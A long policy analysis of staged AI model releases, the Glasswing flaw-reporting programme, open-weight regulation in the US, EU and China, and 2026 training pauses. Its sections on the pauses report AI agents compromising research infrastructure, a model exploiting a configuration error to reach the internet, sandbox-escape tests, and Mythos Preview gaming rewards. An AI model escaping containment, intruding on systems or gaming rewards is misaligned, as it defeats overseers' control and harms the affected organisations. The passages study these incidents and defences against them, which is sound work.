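| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reports patched doubled, but the number of unpatched reports tripled. Anthropic sent about 149 reports a week during this period, while maintainers patched about 23 a week. At that rate, the maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports even if Anthropic sent no more.

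That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some describe nonexistent flaws that need no patch. Anthropic also misses some patches that maintainers release without announcing them. Many reports are still within the usual 90-day disclosure period.

Flaws also wait in a queue before maintainers hear about them. By November, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms judged 94.2% of these to be real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 reviewed flaws on to maintainers. In May, Anthropic had acknowledged that people could not check, report and patch flaws as fast as Mythos Preview found them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

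Anthropic also said in May that maintainers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw. But by then they had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, so the average leaves out the slower patches that weren't finished yet.

### What outsiders made of the results

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, checked Anthropic's claims against its public ledger of individual flaws. He found 202 flaws marked as fixed among 2,736 entries in September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that, by his November count, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries since September but marked only 15 more flaws as fixed, for a total of 217. The ledger also contained 1,654 duplicates and 419 entries that Anthropic had withdrawn.

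Garrity counts 217 fixes, about a third of the 629 that Anthropic gives for the same date. Anthropic's total includes fixes by maintainers who never answered its reports, which may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws, so it has its own commercial interest in the subject. Even Anthropic's figure is small compared with the number of flaws reported.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic sent 45 reports to Daniel Stenberg, who maintains cURL, a widely used program for transferring data. He had analysed 34 by early November. More than half of those, 19, did not describe vulnerabilities, and six described real vulnerabilities of low severity. The security firms, by comparison, rejected only about 6% of the findings they reviewed. One project is too small a sample to overturn the firms' figure, but it shows the work that false reports create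 for maintainers.

Garrity also says that attackers are exploiting almost none of the flaws found through Glasswing. As with GPT-2, the low rate of misuse has two possible explanations: defenders may have fixed the important flaws in time, or attackers may never have wanted to use them. Security researchers can partly distinguish these by checking whether attackers exploit flaws that remain unpatched after publication. If they don't, fixing the others probably prevented few attacks.

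Much hacking does not depend on unknown flaws. The attackers who used ARTEX, for example, relied on stolen credentials and unpatched systems. A model that finds new flaws does little to stop such attackers unless defenders also install updates faster.

No one has published a count of the attacks that the head start prevented. A better test would compare break-ins at organisations that received early access with those at similar organisations that did not, though attackers may have been more interested in one group from the start. On the evidence so far, large software makers with their own security staff benefited, while volunteer maintainers got some fixes but also a lot of extra work.

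### What everyone else received

While Mythos Preview was restricted, Anthropic's less capable public models also helped defenders. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool to its business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code instead of reporting each flaw to a volunteer and waiting. So a defender who can act on the results quickly may gain more from a less capable model than a slow defender gains from the best one.

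Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos Preview because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It later divided its models by the access users needed. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a limited group of approved American organisations and released Fable 5 more widely after a US order had suspended access to both in June.

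On 6 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals on its *Project Glasswing* page (2026). All three include Mythos 5.1, but with different restrictions. Pplware describes them:

- The first level is for defensive work such as confirming flaws and analysing malicious software. Hospitals, local services and open-source maintainers can use it.
- The second also allows authorised attacks, so that companies can test their own systems.
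- The third has the loosest restrictions and is for organisations that run services such as power grids, air traffic control and payments between banks. The US government examines applicants first.

Because Anthropic hosts these models, it can widen access gradually without a final step that it can't reverse.

Developers also release new models before defenders have dealt with the flaws that earlier models found. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November and says it is better at finding flaws. More than 4,000 open-source reports from earlier models still had no known patch.

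### Restricting a skill instead of a model

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it restricted only the strongest hacking functions, which it reserved at first for selected testers such as the US government. Unlike with Mythos Preview, people who wanted help with other work did not have to wait for defenders to finish.

This method withholds less from the public but relies more on safeguards. Ordinary users can try to trick Astra, which people without access to Mythos Preview could not do with that model. Astra's trained refusals do not stop every attempt, so OpenAI also depends on filters.

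Astra's results are too limited to show whether the testers benefited. The two previously unknown flaws that OpenAI reported came from one of its own tests, not from the testers' work. OpenAI later shelved the release of an updated version, GPT-6.1 Astra, so it has also not shown how it would widen access to a stronger model.

### When staging helped

Staging helped most when people could fix the weakness a model would exploit. A software maker can patch a flaw and send the fix to every user. There was no such fix for readers' willingness to believe a plausible news story, and detectors of GPT-2's output were a poor substitute.

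Defenders also had to act quickly. Anthropic gave both Mozilla and volunteer maintainers an early warning, but Mozilla had staff who could act on it at once. The formula for a defender's head start suggests that faster repairs can help more than a longer delay. Glasswing also shows that a better model may barely speed up repairs, because people still have to check and install them. A developer that plans to give defenders a head start should therefore fund reviewers and maintainers as well as provide the model.

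The delay also had to end before an equally capable open model appeared. The students replicated GPT-2 three months before its delay ended. Whether Mythos Preview met this condition depends on the task. About five months after Mythos Preview launched, the open model GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on one test of building attacks but was further behind on broader measures. Partners who had fixed their software by September were better protected than if everyone had received Mythos Preview in April, while projects with unpatched flaws had lost part of their advantage.

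| Release | Could defenders repair the weakness? | Did they act during the delay? | Did a similar open model appear first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No, though readers could become more sceptical | They built detectors that were not accurate enough | Yes, after six months |
| LLaMA | Meta had no particular weakness in mind | No; the restriction lasted a week | The leak made LLaMA itself available |
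| Mythos Preview, large software makers | Yes | Often, as with Firefox | On some tasks, after about five months |
| Mythos Preview, volunteer projects | Yes | In a minority of reported cases | On some tasks, after about five months |

Cancelling Mythos Preview would have removed the risk of someone stealing its weights, but Mozilla would have had to find those 271 flaws some other way. Whether Mozilla would have had more time depends on how much Z.AI relied on closed models to build GLM-5.3. If Z.AI could have built it without them, Firefox would have faced the same open model in August with more of its flaws unrepaired.

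## The record of government rules on publishing weights

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic chose their own release policies and could change them at will. A government can bind every developer under its authority, which partly answers the objection that one company's restraint achieves little while others publish their weights. But by December 2026, governments had made few rules about model weights, and the main ones in the United States, the European Union and China did not ban publication.

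### American advice to monitor

In October 2023 President Biden ordered a study of models whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on information policy, published the study in July 2024. NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It advised the government not to restrict publication, but to collect evidence about risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

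NTIA's advice was not binding, and it dates from a time when open models were much weaker at hacking than GLM-5.3. CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are roughly the kind of monitoring that NTIA recommended. But monitoring limits misuse only if some result leads to action, and NTIA left later officials to decide which results should.

### The 2025 export rule

In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued a rule, mainly about AI chips, that also required a licence to send some model weights abroad. The licence requirement covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and certain allied countries. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, traces the threshold to Biden's 2023 order and notes that SB 53, a California AI safety law, uses the same figure.

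The rule exempted published weights, since US export law generally does not control information that anyone can obtain. A developer would therefore have needed a licence to send a very large model to a company in a restricted country, but not to post the same file online, where that company could download it. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one.

The exemption mattered little at first. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest open models of the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, well under the threshold. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether licensing keeps weights from misusers.

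### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The next American measure restricted the use of hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

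Anthropic could do this only because it hosted the models. The order cut off defenders and ordinary customers along with misusers, and it did not reduce the risk of theft.

Customers could also turn to open models, which no government could switch off. Z.AI published GLM-5.2 four days after the order. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, carried a report that the order had increased interest in open models, especially Chinese ones. The co-founder of a music software company told the reporters that losing Fable had made him see open models as an alternative. By the time of the report, OpenAI had agreed to let the US government approve every customer for GPT-5.6.

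The report's usage figures are weaker evidence. The combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, the marketplace for hosted models, fell from 55% to 33% between January and June. Most of that period came before the order, and customers were already switching because closed models had become expensive. If the order did push some misusers from Claude, which keeps usage records, to private copies of open models, no provider now records what they do.

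深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a trade promotion centre in Shenzhen, listed the order's withdrawal on 6 July, so the order was in force for 24 days at most.

### Testing and threats of sanctions

An August 2026 US framework for testing advanced models left out open-weight models. This is a serious omission for limiting misuse, because testing before release matters most for models that developers cannot withdraw. Including open-weight models would have solved only part of the problem, since the most capable open models came from Chinese developers, whom the US government cannot easily compel to submit a model before release. CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without Z.AI's help only because the weights were already public.

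American officials have considered other ways to pressure those developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), the Commerce Department discussed in 2025 whether to add several Chinese AI companies to its Entity List. American companies would then have needed a licence to get models from the listed firms. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers of leading open models.

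Such measures would mostly affect people who obey them. A hospital or software firm would stop using a Chinese model, while a criminal could still download a copy. Sanctions might reduce misuse indirectly if they persuaded a developer to stop publishing weights, but they could also give the developer less reason to cooperate with American testers.

### What the European Union excuses open models from

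The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the developer is based. Since August 2025, these developers have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act excuses an open model from the first two duties if its licence lets anyone use, change and share it, and if the developer publishes the weights along with information about the model's design and use. Publication already gives outsiders much of what the documentation would contain. The other two duties still apply because the weights show little about where the training data came from.

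This exemption ends when a model presents "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also classify a smaller model as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any risks found, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The reason for the exemption does not apply to these duties, because publishing a model's weights lets people see how it is built but does not make it less dangerous.

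The Act allows developers to publish the weights of models with systemic risk, but they must reduce that risk with safeguards that still work after release. If regulators enforced this duty strictly, and the available safeguards were as easy to remove as refusals are, the Act could keep some models closed without explicitly banning their release.

Some capable open models fall below the threshold, including Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. According to ChinaTalk, the largest Chinese training runs had reached about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026, twice the EU's threshold.

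People who alter published models also have few duties under this part of the Act. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat someone who modifies a model as its developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that trained the original model. Removing a model's refusals uses a tiny fraction of that amount.

The Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how it will apply these rules to open weights.

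### China's proposed thresholds

On 16 October 2026 China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Twenty-three of the additions concern AI. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, counts six proposed bans and 17 proposed licence requirements among these 23.

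One entry would require a licence to export the core technology of a large model. This includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code and details of the model's design. Covering checkpoints prevents a developer from avoiding the rule by sending a nearly finished model abroad. The entry applies if the model meets any one of three tests, as The National Law Review's *China’s Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) confirms:

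- Training took at least 10^26 FLOP. ChinaTalk reports that no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached this level by 20 October.
- The model has at least two trillion weights. Four Chinese models released since mid-2024 did, namely Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Qwen 3.8.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on public evaluations at the time of export. The ranking could concern overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety, training efficiency or something else.

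The first two tests can give very different results for the same model, because many large models use only a small part of their weights for each token. A common rule of thumb for training computation is

F ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights used per token and D is the number of training tokens. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, launched in November, has 2.4 trillion weights but uses only 71 billion per token, according to Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*. On this formula, Alibaba would have to train it on about 235 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP. A model that used all 2.4 trillion weights for every token would get there after about seven trillion.

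The two-trillion test therefore covers models that the FLOP test misses, and it will cover more of them over time. Alibaba said in September that it planned models with five to ten trillion weights (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026). A developer could still avoid this test by building a model with 1.9 trillion weights.

Developers would find the top-ten test harder to avoid and to predict. The draft does not name a ranking body, and rankings often differ. DeepSeek had no model above two trillion weights in October, but its models led OpenRouter in June, so their popularity alone might qualify them.

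A ranking adjusts as models improve, unlike a fixed threshold. The commerce ministry also plans to remove technologies from the list once they are no longer advanced, according to its published answers, which the technology site IT之家 reprints in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). But a ranking measures how a model compares with others, and the danger depends on what the model can do. Ten models will always be in the top ten, even if none is dangerous, and if twenty models can build attacks on well-defended systems, the test could miss half of them.

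Other proposed entries concern a technology's purpose or training data. The draft would ban exporting AI technology that writes and varies malicious code above certain performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It would require a licence for tools that find software flaws and meet set benchmarks.

It would also ban exporting models trained on what Chinese law calls "core data", and require a licence for those trained on less sensitive "important data". A model would be exempt from the licence requirement if important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and the developer met several other conditions. For a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 30 billion tokens.

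### Publication, hosting and registration

Whether a developer needs a licence would depend on how the restricted model reaches people abroad. The table is based on The National Law Review and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), which both draw on the ministry's explanation.

| How people abroad get the restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or other hosted service | No export licence |
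| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence, though the draft does not define "lightweight" |
| The developer's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, possibly automatic |
| A customer's servers abroad | Licence |
| First publication of the weights | Licence, with automatic approval proposed |
| Weights that are already public | No export licence |

Automatic approval would let exports proceed once the developer has registered them, according to a ministry spokesperson quoted in the state-run newspaper Global Times. As described, the rule would notify the government before a developer published a leading model, but would rarely prevent publication. The ministries have not yet settled who would qualify. If they made approval depend on a safety test, the procedure could become a real control on releases.

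The proposed bans could affect open-weight developers more than the licences could, because banned technologies get no automatic approval. If officials decided that a model's hacking skills amounted to a malicious-code tool, its developer would have to remove those skills or keep the weights in China.

The draft leaves out hosted services, which makes sense for protecting the weights because the file stays with the developer. Hosting also keeps misuse where someone could monitor it. But the draft would not require a host to fix weak safeguards like those that attracted attackers to DeepSeek's Flash models.

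An export rule also would not keep weights from misusers inside China. If Vapor Panda works from there, it could keep using new Chinese models even if foreigners lost access. The ministry says it wants to keep dangerous technology from people who might attack sensitive systems, but it is unlikely to be mainly concerned about a group working for the Chinese state.

One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately, on 16 October. Exporters must now register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreigner take control of it. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date, and the ministry can specify other cases. Registration does not require government approval. The form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to publishing a model openly.

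On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a state-media account said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had an interest in presenting the procedure as easy, but the releases show that developers could publish models under the new registration requirement.

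Cloud companies may have more trouble. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, reports that Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks the new paperwork could delay Chinese developers in deploying their best open models with global cloud providers, or prevent them from doing so. Colville also found it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Such delays would mainly affect customers who lack the hardware to run a large model themselves.

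The licences and bans were apparently still proposals in early December. The comment period ended on 15 November, and *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer posted on 3 December, describes the amendments as under consultation. The firm may have written its analysis some weeks earlier, but there was no sign of a final rule.

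### Whether the proposal changed Chinese releases

Within about a month of the announcement, Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights, and Tencent and Moonshot released models with reduced offensive hacking ability. Ding and Anderson describe these changes as following the proposal but quote no company giving the proposal as its reason.

The timing and the model's size suggest a connection. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November, the day after comments closed, and the model's 2.4 trillion weights put it above the proposed threshold. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* adds that Alibaba planned to release smaller versions with open weights, some of which might fall below the threshold.

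The draft rule gave Alibaba little reason to withhold the weights, because it offers automatic approval for open releases and excludes weights that are already public. ChinaTalk points out that this encourages developers to publish large models quickly, before any final rule. If Alibaba was worried about the licence, it could have registered and published in November, as DeepSeek and MiniMax apparently did in October.

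Alibaba also had commercial reasons to keep the weights private. Customers who want Qwen4-Max must use Alibaba's service, whereas anyone could host a published model and charge less. Alibaba had already kept the weights of Qwen 3.6 Plus private before the proposal, although Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, presents the Qwen4-Max decision as a break with earlier Qwen flagships. Meta made a similar change with Muse Spark in April, when the United States had no such rule.

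The proposal is a more plausible cause of the reduced hacking ability, because the draft would ban the export of some offensive tools outright. But the companies had other reasons to reduce it, too. Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the announcement, Z.AI reviewed the model and warned organisations about flaws in their systems. CrowdStrike's October report on Vapor Panda gave developers another reason for caution. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' hacking ability would reach a level at which people could do real harm with it.

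Alibaba's method also suggests that it decided early. It filtered material on offensive hacking out of parts of its training data, according to the South China Morning Post, as quoted by Mint. Developers usually filter data before pre-training, and pre-training takes weeks or months, but Qwen4-Max appeared only 31 days after the proposal. Alibaba may have filtered only the data for later, shorter training stages. It may also have known about the proposal in advance, since the ministry says it consulted leading companies before publishing the draft.

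In August, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights whenever it wanted, so it must have found the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open models bring Chinese companies customers, talent and goodwill abroad. He doubted that officials would restrict them out of fear of dissidents, whom the state can trace by other means, but thought hacking threats to Chinese interests might change their minds. The hacking entries in the October draft fit that prediction.

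The proposal may therefore have strengthened decisions the companies already had reasons to make, but the evidence does not show that it caused them. Their behaviour after a final rule would be better evidence. If the ministry approves open releases automatically and Alibaba still withholds its flagships, the reason is probably commercial. If Alibaba publishes models just under two trillion weights and withholds larger ones, the threshold is probably the reason.

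### How far the rules reach

The next table compares the main measures.

| Measure | What triggers it | Whom it binds | Does it restrict publishing weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA advice, 2024 | Nothing | Nobody | No |
| US export rule, 2025, withdrawn | A closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP | Exporters of the weights | No |
| US order, June 2026, withdrawn | Foreign access to two named models | Anthropic | No, it concerned models whose weights were private |
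| EU AI Act | Systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Developers that offer models in the EU | It imposes duties but no ban |
| China's Announcement 48, proposed | Any one of three tests, or separate entries on data and purpose | Exporters of technology from China | Licence with automatic approval, but no export of banned technology |

People can easily download published weights from other countries, so the least restrictive country with a capable developer largely determines what misusers can get. If the United States had banned publication in June 2026, people there could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 from China. A Chinese ban on the same date would have had a much larger effect, because Chinese companies published most of the leading open models. That effect would shrink if developers elsewhere caught up and kept publishing.

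A rule on publishing weights does not by itself prevent theft of the weights or misuse of hosted services, but governments can add security requirements, as the EU does for models with systemic risk.

### Whether to act before harm appears

Few people in the current American debate openly ask for a general ban on open weights. In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit them. The signatories argued that defenders need capable models, but a developer can give defenders access without publishing the weights. Some signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells chips to people who run open models.

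Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not sign, but he says his company has never advocated a ban. SiliconANGLE reports that he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants the government to require safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, whether open or closed. He also wants it to control exports of advanced chips and prevent large-scale distillation.

How much required testing would restrict open models depends on what happens when a model fails. If the developer could publish it anyway, testing would only inform people about the danger. If failure barred publication, testing would be a release control limited to dangerous models. Even a rule that treated open and closed models alike would burden open developers more, because a closed developer could respond to a bad result by adding filters and monitoring its users. Anthropic sells access to closed models and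 would benefit from that difference, which is a reason to check the argument carefully but does not make it wrong.

Özcan and colleagues at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, have proposed a more gradual scheme, in which the openness of a release would depend on a thorough risk assessment and demonstrated safety. A regulator applying this might let anyone download a low-risk model, limit a riskier one to vetted researchers, and allow only hosted access to the most dangerous models. This would match restrictions to danger better than a count of weights does.

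However, a tiered scheme relies heavily on tests of what a skilled attacker could do with a model after fine-tuning it, and researchers cannot yet estimate this reliably. A developer that assesses its own model also has a reason to choose a lenient tier. If a regulator places a model in too lenient a tier, it cannot correct the mistake once the weights are published, whereas it can later relax a tier that proves too strict. Regulators therefore have a reason to start with a stricter tier when tests disagree, though this delays the benefits of models that turn out to be harmless.

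Scott Alexander, who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, has argued that open models should not be restricted until they cause harm. Waiting preserves the known benefits of open weights while the harms remain speculative. The uneventful full release of GPT-2 partly supports this approach. A restriction adopted in 2019 and never lifted could have blocked years of useful research for little gain.

The main difficulty with waiting for harm before making a rule is that the government cannot then recall the model that caused it. If investigators notice serious misuse three months after a model's release, and the government needs another six months to make a rule, other developers will keep publishing during those nine months. In 2026, Z.AI and Moonshot published GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 within about three months. The new rule could protect people only from models better than the ones already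 in circulation.

A government that waits for a proven case of misuse needs someone to notice the harm and trace it to a model, which is especially hard when attackers run private copies. It could therefore still be waiting long after misuse has become common.

For hacking, Vapor Panda's use of DeepSeek may already meet the condition. Someone who favours waiting could reply that restricting weights might have prevented little of that campaign. People can also patch software and learn from each attack, which makes waiting for better evidence less risky.

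Waiting for evidence of harm is much riskier with models that could help people make biological weapons, because the first clear evidence might be an outbreak. The delay before a rule took effect would then come on top of the time needed to develop a vaccine. The 2025 trial found no large benefit to novices from that year's models, so it gives no urgent reason to restrict models of that generation. For stronger models, a government could decide based on similar trials run before publication.

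## The record of limits and pauses on training

Rules on publishing weights do not prevent the theft of weights from a developer's servers. Training control could prevent it, but the term covers three different measures. Companies have paused parts of their own training. The US government has restricted the chips that Chinese developers can buy. Researchers have proposed international limits on the size of training runs, which governments have not adopted.

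### OpenAI's pauses

The company pauses came during a series of incidents in 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta got into other organisations' computer systems without permission, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

Most of the paused work was reinforcement learning. In this stage, which follows pre-training, a model attempts many tasks and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. The tasks run inside software called environments, many of which let the model write and execute code.

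On 20 July OpenAI shut down a service it used for training because its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) attributes the slowdown to the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. During the pause the company better isolated its training systems from the internet and extended its monitoring. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

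OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, while it continued smaller-scale training to check its safeguards. The larger runs it delayed were for future versions of Astra. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time the company stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that both resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

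OpenAI used those days to have teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own set-up, some of which let them reach the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) explains that Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in their source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. They have now released one, which protects people well beyond OpenAI. OpenAI could have run the same search without stopping its training, though it would have had less reason to hurry.

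### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic stopped using higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks in the summer while it built a program to detect models trying to break out of them. By 31 August most of the training had resumed, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Some environments remained paused pending human review or a better version of the detector.

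Anthropic also took the more unusual step of postponing pre-training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The main reasons were to protect the weights better and to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. Amodei (2026) announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no particular incident caused it.

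Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that small-scale research continued and that Anthropic would wait longer if its security was still inadequate in January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff, many from the teams that train models, to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others. It also began requiring separate, tightly restricted computers for its most sensitive models.

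| Pause | What stopped | Length | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Work resumed in stages, with more isolation and monitoring |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The run restarted |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Training resumed without internet access |
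| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Most of the training resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 |

### Whether any pause kept weights from existing

OpenAI's pauses delayed further training but are not known to have prevented any model from being developed. Reinforcement learning starts from weights produced by pre-training, so a thief could have taken those weights during the pauses. The pauses did not stop releases either. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic released Fable 5.1 while some of its training was paused, probably because that model had already finished training. OpenAI released Astra in September.

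Anthropic has also abandoned weights after making them. In February it noticed that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards without completing its tasks, so it discarded three days of reinforcement learning and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. This removed the behavior, but Anthropic still finished the model. The abandoned weights could still be stolen unless the company deleted them.

The November delay is the only case in which a developer put off training a model partly to keep others from stealing its weights. METR had recommended something similar when it urged developers to secure their weights before building more powerful models.

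How Anthropic uses the six weeks matters more than the delay itself. Suppose thieves would steal the new weights at a constant rate of 0.25 a year. Not having the weights for six weeks avoids about a 3% chance of theft. If better security then halves the rate, the chance of theft in the model's first year falls from 22% to 12%. Anthropic could have made the same improvements while training the model, but it would have had a more valuable file to guard in the meantime and fewer staff free to work on security.

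Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports, although it had released updates to Mythos and Fable earlier in November. So the company delayed training mainly to address theft and the model's own conduct, and delayed release to address misuse by customers.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI trained GPT-6.1 Astra, an updated version of its leading model, but then decided not to release it as planned. KTVU reports that the decision came on 28 September, after OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, including the risk of the model acting without authorisation. The company kept the base model for further work.

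Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra prevented customers from misusing it just as effectively as cancelling its training would have, but it left the weights on OpenAI's servers, within reach of thieves and staff. However, OpenAI found the problem by testing the trained model. If it had cancelled the run, it would not have learned how such a model behaves or had a base model to improve.

### What outsiders can check

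Outsiders can see whether a developer has published a model's weights much more easily than whether it has stopped training. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the run begin. A reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pre-training one group of models and now needed its chips for the later stages. Another reader replied that an employee would probably expose a false claim that the chief executive had made so publicly.

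Some evidence suggests that the delay is real. Anthropic disclosed it to investors on 26 October, in the document it filed before selling shares to the public, and said the reason was to protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches notes that a false statement in such a document carries legal risk, and accepts that Anthropic moved something. But the company alone will decide when its security is good enough, and its general safety policy does not constrain it much either. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy sets public goals for security and other safeguards but makes clear that they are not hard commitments.

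Competition also limits how long a company will wait. Amodei wrote that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is a large part of such a lead. Rivals kept working during the pauses. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, and Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in November. In the summer, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) and the LessWrong commentary both stressed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping altogether.

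Withholding a finished model can also put its developer at a disadvantage. Amodei said in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

### Limits on chips

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, and it has changed the rules several times. The controls make large runs in China more expensive or slower to arrange, but they do not forbid any training run. They apply to every developer there, whatever it intends to do with its weights.

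Chinese developers have trained many capable open models under the controls, including DeepSeek's R1, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. If the aim was to prevent such models, the controls failed. Attackers outside China can download these models, and groups such as Vapor Panda have used DeepSeek's models against hundreds of targets.

The controls may still have delayed these models or made them weaker. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. The size of Chinese training runs is also consistent with a chip shortage. The largest run up to October 2026 used less than a third of the computation that Epoch AI speculatively estimates for GPT-5, which came out more than a year earlier. Smaller budgets and different business plans could explain some of the difference.

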